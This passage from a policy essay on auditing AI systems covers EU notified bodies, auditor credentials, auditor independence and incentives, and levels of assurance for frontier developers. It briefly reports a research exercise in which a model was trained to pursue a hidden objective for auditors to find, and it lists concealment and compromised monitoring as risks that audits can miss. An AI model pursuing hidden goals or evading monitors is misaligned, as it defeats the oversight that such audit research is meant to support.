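Such certificates still have some value, because a company where nobody is responsible for testing will probably miss more faults than one with a named manager and a schedule. The certificate is evidence that a company has this kind of manager and schedule, much as a compliance audit is evidence that a developer followed its own framework. It misleads buyers who take it as a judgement on the product.

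Certification firms have started to sell examinations of products as well. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI had introduced schemes for high-risk biometric systems, large language model performance, and product risk management. A scheme that measures performance is closer to what the pharmacist wants to know. Its value will depend on the tests and on whether BSI's examiners would notice when a model passed one for the wrong reasons.

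### Which AI systems need a notified body in Europe?

The EU's AI Act gives outside assessors a limited legal role. It requires a "conformity assessment", which shows that a system meets the Act's requirements, only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can enter that class in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, for which existing product law already requires an outside assessment, or it may serve a sensitive purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring or education.

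| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and most other listed purposes | The provider itself |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |
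| AI in vehicles and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery | Nobody under the AI Act, because other laws govern these products |

Jacobs and colleagues describe these routes in detail, including an exception for biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities. The "provider" is the company that develops the system, or commissions it, and sells it under its own name.

A provider of software that ranks job applicants can therefore assess itself, which makes the European conformity assessment for hiring tools a first-party audit. New York City's rule covers much less, but a company that sold the same tool in both places would need an outsider to calculate its impact ratio in New York, while it could check its own data, documentation and human oversight in Paris.

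For AI in products, the Act borrows assessment procedures from older laws. This avoids assessing the same medical device twice, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that the resulting classification doesn't adequately account for risks specific to AI. For instance, whether an AI component in a toy counts as high-risk depends on whether toy law already requires an outside assessment. Legislators wrote most product laws to address physical hazards, but the software in a physically safe toy can still give a child terrible advice.

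### How a government designates a notified body

A testing organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of its member state and names the types of AI system it wants to assess. The authority checks its independence, its procedures and its staff's knowledge of the relevant technology. Most applicants will probably attach an accreditation certificate, but the Act as adopted (European Union, 2024) lets those without one supply documentary evidence instead. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't.

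A designation covers only particular types of system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of codes to specify them. Some codes refer to kinds of product, some to the three kinds of biometric system, and others to the technology, with separate codes for machine learning on images and video, machine learning on text, and generative AI. A body that wanted to assess cameras that recognise emotions would presumably have to apply under both the emotion-recognition code and the image code, and show that it had suitable staff for each.

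The amendments also reduce duplicate paperwork. Where the relevant product law allows it, an organisation can apply once to be designated under both that law and the AI Act. An organisation already designated under several product laws has to apply only once for AI.

The code list shows that EU legislators expect competence to vary by technology, but not how an authority should test it. The Commission's proposal for the amendments, available on the parliamentary document exchange IPEX, included a plan for guidelines on the competences of these bodies and the procedure for designating them. Until those guidelines exist, member states could reasonably set different requirements for equally qualified applicants.

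### How many bodies are ready, and by when?

The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the listed purposes, including biometrics and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Existing notified bodies for those products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that applies on the last day would leave its government just over six months to decide before the product requirements take effect.

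The Act's section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, but designation has hardly begun. As of 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), nine member states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, twelve had done so in part, and six had named neither. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May that designation procedures could start only once further European and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, there are probably still no bodies designated under the AI Act at the end of 2026.

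Team-NB's members want a quick and simple route to designation, so they have a reason to stress the danger of delay. Germany's TÜV association, which represents large testing companies, takes a similar position. Its press release, carried in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), welcomed the country's new AI law and called for efficient designation procedures to follow quickly.

An existing notified body for medical devices may assess the AI in products it already covers, provided that its current notification included a check of the AI Act's main rules on independence and competence. Biometric systems had no notified bodies under earlier product law, so they need newly designated ones, and their deadline is eight months earlier. If designation starts in early 2027, the first bodies will have less than a year to get government approval and complete their first assessments.

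The longer standards are delayed, the more biometrics providers will have to turn to notified bodies that don't yet exist, because a provider can assess itself only if it fully applies recognised standards or common specifications. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard so far. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still developing the others. The transitional rules relieve some of the pressure, since systems already on the market are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but that also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline.

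The only published standard covers quality management. In Europe too, then, assessors can check how a company organises its work using an agreed text, but agreed tests of how accurate or robust the system is will come later.

### Credentials for individual auditors

Accreditation and designation apply to organisations. The person who examines an AI system may hold a personal credential or none. Personal credentials differ most in what they require before the exam.

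| Route | Entry condition | Examination | Continuing education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors | An existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's own for information systems | Multiple choice, on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | Required |
| AI Governance Professional, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals | None | Multiple choice, on AI law, risk and governance | Required |
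| Certified public accountant in the United States | A degree and supervised experience, on terms that vary by state | Four-part national exam, mostly on accounting, auditing and tax | Required by states |
| UK government roadmap (2025) | Not yet decided | None yet | Not yet decided |

ISACA's certificate, introduced in 2025, is the closest thing to a credential specifically for AI auditing. It adds AI to skills that candidates have already shown, such as gathering evidence and testing controls. The IAPP certificate suits people who manage AI inside a company, but it isn't proof of auditing skill. Both exams rely on multiple-choice questions, which can test whether a candidate knows what training data is but not whether the candidate would notice that a company had supplied the wrong data.

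The accountants' route is much longer and has legal force, since a state board can take away an accountant's licence. Little of it concerns AI, so the profession combines its methods with other people's technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' institute, AICPA, and AIUC, the company behind a standard for AI agents. An accountant examines the audited company's controls, and a separate certification adds quarterly technical testing of its AI agents.

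The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025 started with individual auditors rather than firms. It proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI auditors need, with a professional certification or registration scheme to follow. Starting with individuals makes sense because accrediting a firm requires a settled standard, whereas a skills framework can begin with what good auditors already do. But the roadmap created no credential, so a client in 2025 could not have used it to choose an auditor.

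There seems to be no published evidence that holders of any of these credentials conduct better AI audits than other people. The certificates are new, few audits are public, and nobody has given holders and non-holders the same system to examine. A study of US accountants suggests that a stricter entry requirement can shrink a profession without visibly improving it. States raised the education requirement for accountants to 150 credit hours at different times. The economist John Barrios found that the change reduced the number of people entering the profession, but he found no difference in quality, as measured by career outcomes, between accountants who had qualified under the new rule and those who hadn't. Career outcomes are an indirect measure of quality, and an extra year of general study differs from a course on AI auditing.

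### Can any test keep up with the technology?

Many AI specialists would object that all these credentials test the wrong things and change too slowly. Exam writers need a stable body of knowledge, but the techniques for testing AI models change every few months. A certificate from early 2024 would probably have covered little about AI agents that browse, spend money and write code on their own, so its holder could be qualified only to audit a kind of system that companies no longer build.

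The objection is strongest for technical testing. Someone who learned last year's methods for making a model misbehave may find that none of them works on this year's model, and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The objection is much weaker for the rest of an auditor's work. To notice that the CV-screening company had supplied records only for applicants who passed an earlier filter, the auditor needed to ask where the records came from and compare their number with the number of applications. Auditors knew to do this long before machine learning, and an exam can reasonably test whether a candidate would think of it. Methods for statistical sampling, interviewing and handling conflicts of interest also change slowly.

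#### Mixed teams

One reply is to stop expecting one person to know everything. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for the whole job. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that call for both, but the argument is sound. An internal audit head quoted in *Who Audits the Auditors?* similarly wanted lawyers, product staff and model developers on an audit.

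On a team of accountants and engineers, the accountant may assume that the engineer checked whether the test data matched real use, while the engineer assumes that the accountant did, because it was a question about records. Somebody has to know enough about both jobs to assign such questions. A rule that only requires the team to have the right skills collectively, as California's registry law does, won't ensure this. It would help to require one named person to state in writing who examined each part of the system.

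#### Narrower and shorter credentials

A credential can also be limited to particular kinds of AI. The EU's codes let a testing body claim competence in, say, image systems without claiming it for generative AI. This is more accurate than a general title of "AI auditor", but the list of codes can become outdated. It puts "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents, under a single code, although auditing an agent that books travel takes very different expertise from auditing one that controls laboratory equipment. The Commission can amend the list, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If the codes were very narrow, however, each might have only one or two qualified bodies.

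Short validity periods deal with the speed of change more directly. An auditor could, for example, pass the slow-changing part of an exam once and retake the technical part each year. The quarterly retesting that Desai describes keeps the findings about a product current, but it doesn't ensure that the tester's methods are up to date. Annual exams, however, would take up a larger share of a small audit firm's income than a large one's, and they would still measure knowledge more than performance.

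#### Trial audits of systems with known faults

The most convincing way to test auditors is to have them do an audit. Laboratories are already tested this way. An organiser sends each laboratory a sample whose contents the organiser knows, such as water with a measured amount of lead, and compares the laboratory's results with the true value. An organiser of AI trials could build a hiring tool with a hidden filter, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice only in one language, or a file of release records with several missing approvals. The auditor would examine it under normal conditions and report the findings.

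Researchers at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who were not told the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The exercise showed that such trials are feasible and that organisers who want to compare auditors' skill have to give them all the same access.

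A trial needs enough faults to separate skill from luck. Suppose the organiser plants ten faults of similar difficulty and passes any auditor who finds at least eight. If detections are independent, an auditor who catches 90% of such faults on average will pass about 93% of the time, and one who catches only 60% will still pass about 17% of the time. With twenty faults and a pass mark of sixteen, the weaker auditor's pass rate falls to about 5% and the stronger auditor's rises to about 96%. The organiser would also have to include components without faults and penalise false alarms, or an auditor could pass by reporting a fault everywhere.

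A trial's organiser can plant only the faults it has thought of, while the most dangerous ones in a frontier model may be of a kind nobody has imagined. Auditors who know that a fault exists will also search harder than they would for a friendly client in the last week of a contract. Details of the trials would leak, so organisers would have to keep building new ones, and a realistic imitation of a whole company would be expensive. Even so, trials would show how often an auditor finds the planted faults, which no current credential does.

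An accreditation body could run such trials as part of its assessment, and a government that designates or licenses auditors could make them a condition of entry. New firms without the experience that Illinois asks for could also show their competence by finding the faults.

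## What makes an auditor independent, and who should pay?

A trial audit can show that an auditor is able to find a fault, but not whether the auditor would report it to a client who is about to decide on next year's contract.

An auditor is independent to the extent that it has nothing to gain or lose from which conclusion it reaches. Commercial auditors are rarely fully independent, because the auditee usually chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that the auditee hired the auditor directly in every third-party audit market they knew of. The EU's Digital Services Act later adopted the same arrangement for large online platforms.

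There is good evidence that this arrangement affects what auditors report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits outside AI and finds the same pattern in several industries. For example, car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to leave stations that fail their cars, so lenient stations gain customers. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

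### When does honesty pay?

Suppose a firm audits a frontier developer every year for $2 million, of which $500,000 is profit. The developer will keep the firm for another four years after a clean report, but there is a 50% chance that it will hire someone else if the firm reports a serious breach. Reporting the breach therefore costs the firm 0.5 × 4 × $500,000, or $1 million, in expected profit.

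Suppose the firm finds a breach and leaves it out of the report. If anyone discovers the omission, the firm will lose $8 million in future profit from all its clients. Honest reporting is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 12.5%, because only then does the expected loss exceed the $1 million the firm gains by staying silent. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $400,000, so the firm can expect to make $600,000 more by staying silent.

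A policy can change any of the three numbers.

- The value of the renewal. If the firm also expects to earn $1 million a year in profit from advising the developer, a bad report puts $3 million at risk, and honesty pays only if the chance of discovery is above 37.5%. If a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer has no renewal to offer.
- The chance of discovery. Someone has to repeat part of the audit, or the firm can be fairly sure that nobody will notice.
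- The loss on discovery. A start-up with only $2 million of future profit to lose needs a 50% chance of discovery to keep it honest. Under the FRONTIER Act, as drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It would mainly have its licence to lose.

Banning fees that depend on the result does not change this calculation, because the firm earns the same $2 million this year whatever it reports, and the pressure comes from fees in later years.

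Many auditors would report the breach anyway, out of professional pride or conscience, but an auditor can be biased without deciding to cheat. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even when they mean to. An auditor who likes a client and hopes to be hired again may sincerely judge that a missing safety test was a minor lapse.

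### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

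The court that created the scheme included several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. The scheme still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although an honest one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

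In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, selected at random, came under new rules, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
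3. Engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

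Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know they might be checked. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

False reporting was routine under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

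Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors volunteering for the scheme can't explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

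Nearly all the reductions prompted by honest reports came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

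Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive. They tested all four parts of the reform together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay without checks would only enrich auditors, and checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

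### What carries over to AI?

Of the lessons from Gujarat, the one about safeguards applies most directly to AI audits. Gujarat had qualified auditors, compulsory rotation and the power to strike off auditors who cheated, yet auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. The AI laws of 2026 rely on similar safeguards and mostly let developers choose and pay their auditors. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to children's toys and found that every system in which the auditee picks and pays the auditor also requires accreditation. Illinois will let developers pick and pay their auditors without requiring accreditation.

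Back-checks would also suit many AI audits. A second team could recalculate the impact ratio of a hiring tool from the original applications, or check whether a manager signed off each model before release. The team would need the same records and the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep both after the first audit. A back-check would reveal little if the company had since replaced the model.

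The method works less well for adequacy assessments. Auditors in Gujarat were measuring something with a true value, and checkers used the same equipment and procedures as they did. If two honest assessors disagree about whether a safeguard against biological weapons is good enough, nobody can say which one is wrong. A bonus for matching the second assessor would reward guessing that assessor's opinion. A checker could still verify the facts behind the judgement, such as whether the assessor ran the tests listed in the report.

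Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. If only four firms can audit frontier developers and two of them have conflicts with a particular developer, a lottery between the other two leaves little choice. AI auditors also need longer to learn how a client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books.

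The plants were small and medium-sized businesses whose regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the previous year. Frontier developers are much more powerful, and no AI regulator has a comparable record of penalties. Better incentives would probably make AI auditors more truthful, but the experiment is weaker evidence that developers would change their behavior in response.

### The independence clauses of 2026

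| Rule | Barred ties | Pay linked to results | Staff moving between auditor and auditee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, for IVOs | Dependence on the assessed company's operations or management, or control by it | Barred; reasonable market rates allowed | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405, for registered auditors | Any interest or relationship likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | Not mentioned, but the general rule probably covers it | No job talks during the audit; a 12-month wait for some former staff of the auditee |
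| Illinois SB 315 | A financial interest of either party in the other | Barred | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance auditors | A financial interest of either party in the other | Barred | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVOs | Ties that compromise independence from the AI industry as a whole | Left to regulations | IVOs must audit their own staff and leaders for independence |

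None of these clauses stops a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report, so the hypothetical firm above could comply with the financial rules in every row and still risk losing $1 million for reporting honestly.

The Illinois rule against financial interests is clear in simple cases, such as an auditor that owns shares in the developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it covers interests held by "either the developer or the auditor". The rule is less clear if the auditing firm owns no shares in the developer but its lead auditor kept some from an old job there. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* would at least require the audit report to list conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. Readers could then discount the report, but only after the audit was over.

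A rule that covers only ties between an auditor and the developer it audits also misses the auditor's ties to that developer's competitors. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer has no financial interest in a competing developer, so it could audit the competitor under the Illinois rule. It might be too harsh, to please its main client, or too lenient, because a strict precedent would later apply to that client too. The FRONTIER Act would address this problem by requiring IVOs to be independent of the whole industry. IVOs would also have to report their funding sources and would lose their licence if a material change compromised their independence, and the Comptroller General would review the market's independence every year. But each very large developer would still choose its own IVO.

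SB 813's clause is more permissive. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses and is to report each year any change in funding that bears on its independence. How strict the clause is will depend on criteria the state agency has yet to write.

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on employment, but they are weaker than those in its earlier drafts. The versions on CalMatters show that the 2025 bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can begin job talks as soon as it ends. The final law also narrowed a 12-month rule for people moving from the auditee to the auditor. An auditing firm can't assign someone to an audit if they worked for the auditee in the past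 year and their job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

### Bans on selling advice, and rotation

If auditors could not sell other services to auditees, they would have less to lose from an unfavorable report. The United States restricted such sales for auditors of public companies in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. Raji and colleagues suggest that an oversight board for AI auditors could consider a similar ban.

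Most of the evidence reviewed suggests that selling other services to clients can bias auditors and other advisers. Financial auditors did lower-quality work when clients were willing to buy other services from them in future. Car-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the company other services. In one study, however, the prospect of other sales did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

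The main drawback of banning auditors from consulting is a smaller supply of auditors. Consulting can support a young firm between audits, and firms learn how testing processes go wrong by helping companies build them. If the ban covered only the companies a firm audits, the firm could still advise others and keep much of this income. AB 1405 is narrower still. It stops auditors from evaluating systems they helped build, but a firm could probably audit a company's hiring tool while advising the company on an unrelated chatbot, unless the agency decided that the relationship impaired the firm's independence.

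Rotation limits how long an auditor can serve the same client. US law requires public companies' audit firms to change the lead partner periodically. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for changing the whole firm, but Congress did not adopt the idea. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, which supports rotation. But a study of partner rotation found few benefits apart from more corrections to published accounts in a new partner's first two years, perhaps because the new partner notices errors the previous one missed.

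Rotation also discards knowledge, since an auditor who has spent a year learning how a developer tests its models will probably miss less in the second. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, presumably because a firm with a lenient reputation could easily find another plant to audit. With only a handful of qualified AI auditors, rotation could lead two firms to exchange clients every few years, each knowing that the other will soon review its work. That might make both more careful or encourage them to go easy on each other.

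### Assignment by a regulator, and levies

Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should ideally choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay, so that the auditee doesn't do both. The Gujarat results are the strongest support for this. Having a third party assign the auditor is the most effective way to remove the auditor's incentive to please the auditee in order to be rehired, provided that the auditee can't influence the next assignment.

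Assigning clients to auditors for a fixed fee also removes a reason to do good work. Auditors may do the minimum, which is why the back-checks and the bonus mattered. A regulator could also choose auditors badly, or give in to pressure from a powerful developer. Developers have a legitimate interest in who sees their most sensitive systems, so they could object to an auditor on security grounds. A rule would have to limit such objections, or a developer could keep objecting until it got the auditor it wanted.

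A fixed-term contract is a less drastic option. The developer would choose its auditor for, say, three years, with no right to end the contract early or renew it, so the auditor would not have to worry about renewal. This is only a partial fix, because a reputation for leniency would still help the auditor win contracts from other developers.

Assigning auditors requires funding, and a levy on developers is the obvious source. Illinois's engrossed bill already charges each large frontier developer a share of the state's cost of administering the law, but developers still buy their own audits. A legislature could extend the levy to cover audits, with each developer's share based on its size or the difficulty of its audit, and never on the findings.

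The expense is a weak objection for the largest companies. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's upper tier would have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and an audit costing $10 million a year would add about 0.3% to that. A levy would be harder to justify for a small company that sells one CV-screening tool. A levy would also let legislators weaken every audit at once by cutting the budget. No one has tested a permanent levy for AI audits. The Gujarat experiment didn't test a permanent levy either, because its central pool was money the researchers had raised for the study.

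### Insurers and donors

An insurer that must pay for a company's accidents has a reason to want auditors to report problems honestly. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen has proposed using this incentive in financial auditing. Companies would buy insurance to protect investors against misstated accounts, and the insurers would hire the auditors. AIUC promotes a related model for AI agents that combines insurance, a standard and regular testing.

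There is little direct evidence on how well it works for insurers to hire auditors, since they have not taken on this role in finance and AI insurance is new. The approach seems most promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a customer-service agent that gives unauthorised refunds. Insurers can learn from these claims which audits predict losses, and stop hiring auditors who miss problems.

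Insurance is poorly suited to catastrophes because policies limit what the insurer pays. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for an audit that would prevent only the additional damage. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so such a policy would reach its limit at about the bill's property damage threshold. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that required harsh auditors could lose business to one that didn't.

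An auditor funded by donations does not need money from the developers it audits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has relied largely on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It therefore doesn't depend on developers to renew its contracts, but it has to keep its donors happy, and some of them have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. Donors can also stop giving at any time, and they may reasonably ask why charity should cover a business cost for some of the world's richest companies. Philanthropy seems better suited to funding new tests and investigations of neglected harms than to funding audits that the law requires every year.

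### Conflicts that fee rules miss

An individual auditor may have more at stake than the firm. Suppose a researcher at an evaluation firm earns $200,000 a year and could earn $700,000 at the developer under audit. A reputation for being difficult could cost that researcher $500,000 a year, as much as the firm's yearly profit from the client in the earlier example. Neither a levy nor an assigned auditor would remove this incentive.

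A waiting period after the audit, like the one that California dropped, would help. But good researchers might refuse to become auditors if the work closed off some of the best-paid jobs in their field. A rule could cover only the people who sign the report or lead the testing, and the auditing firm could pay them more in return. Hiring a company's former employees as auditors is less worrying and often useful, since they know where the company hides its problems. But they may hold shares in the company, have friends among the people they are auditing, or have to judge decisions they once supported.

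Developers can influence auditors through access to models as well as through payment. Evaluators often need early access, free usage or special permissions that only the developer can give, and they use them for their own research as well as for audits. A developer can give a friendly evaluator early access to its next model and make a critical evaluator wait for the public release. A rule about "financial interest" may not cover this because no money changes hands, although AB 1405's broader ban on relationships that impair independence might. Audit reports could list everything of value that the auditor received from the developer in the past year, including free usage valued at its market price. A legal right to access would help more, because the developer could not withdraw it.

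Social ties are the hardest to regulate. AI safety is a small field, and evaluators and developers' safety staff have often studied together, worked for the same organisations or become close friends. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices get to know its staff even better. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. Financial auditing rules prohibit certain close relationships, but barring everyone with a friend at a frontier developer would exclude most of the people who understand frontier models.

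An auditing firm can reduce the danger by having someone without such ties review the evidence before the report goes out. The reviewer could come from aviation safety or financial auditing, and would not need to know how to build a model to ask why the team classed a missed test as minor. They also would not have to face the developer's staff socially afterwards.

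## What does an audit check, and how sure must its conclusion be?

A law on audits has to specify the standard a company is held to and how strong the evidence must be. Even a competent and independent auditor can produce a worthless report by applying a weak standard or by drawing a confident conclusion from two weeks of tests.

### Passing the audit and failing the assessment

Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a frontier developer writes most of the standard it is audited against. The enrolled text of the Illinois law lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for unreleased models and the response to incidents. The developer must describe its approach to each, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong safeguards should be.

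Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 100 questions about engineering a dangerous virus, and to add a filter to any model that answers more than 80 correctly. A new model answers 74 correctly. Staff record the score, a manager signs the release form, and the model goes on sale without a filter. A compliance auditor finds the score and the signature, and reports that the developer followed its framework.

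An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose it finds that the questions cover textbook knowledge, while the model's real strength is fixing failed experiments. It estimates a 0.5% chance that the unfiltered model will contribute to an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is therefore $5 billion, which exceeds the IVO's $3 billion estimate of the benefits, so the developer fails. A filter that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss to $1 billion, and the developer would pass.

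A developer can also break its framework without making its model less safe. For example, staff might skip the weaker of two promised tests for the same danger. The auditor then has to decide whether the lapse matters. The standard in both texts is whether the developer "substantially complied", but neither defines the phrase. A developer that followed its framework in 39 of 40 releases may have broken it for its most dangerous model.

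The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy can give odd results. If the benefits in the example were $20 billion, the model would pass without the filter, even if it cost only $10 million and would prevent $4 billion in expected damage. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a model could pass because it is valuable to its customers while the risk falls on people who never use it. And an equally honest IVO that put the chance of an attack at 0.05% would calculate an expected loss of $500 million and approve the original model. A rule that required every safeguard worth its cost would require the filter, but assessors would still disagree about the probabilities.

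Developers can also change the standard. Illinois lets them revise a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model got 85 questions right could apparently raise its threshold to 90, release the model without a filter and publish its reasons three weeks later. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a similar 30-day rule but would also have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. If these included minimum safeguards, even a compliance audit would provide some evidence of adequacy.

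The federal audit would be narrower than the Illinois one because it would cover only the framework, not the developer's other duties. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticised a similar audit in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law because it would not test whether a developer's public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

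Accountants offer different degrees of confidence. For limited assurance, an accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports finding nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant also checks transactions against invoices, confirms balances with banks and tests the company's controls, then gives an opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, since a well-planned fraud can escape all these checks.

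Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act specifies a level of assurance. One auditor could spend three weeks reading documents and another could spend six months repeating the developer's tests, and both could report that the developer had substantially complied.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show such differences. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The cost figures are rough estimates from January 2026.

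| Level | Typical length and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, including some with safety filters off; selected documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; repeats of the company's own tests; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
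| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit in some other fields. The auditor might correctly find that the company's best-known chatbot is well controlled but never learn about an internal model with more permissions and fewer safeguards.

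At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model under test is the one customers use, but still works from samples. If a manager overrode a failed test in one of 40 releases, an auditor who examines 10 releases at random has a 25% chance of finding it. AAL-3 aims to catch most deliberate concealment, and AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

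Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the best existing practice, expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still described outside evaluations as mostly tests through external interfaces before release, which is roughly AAL-1.

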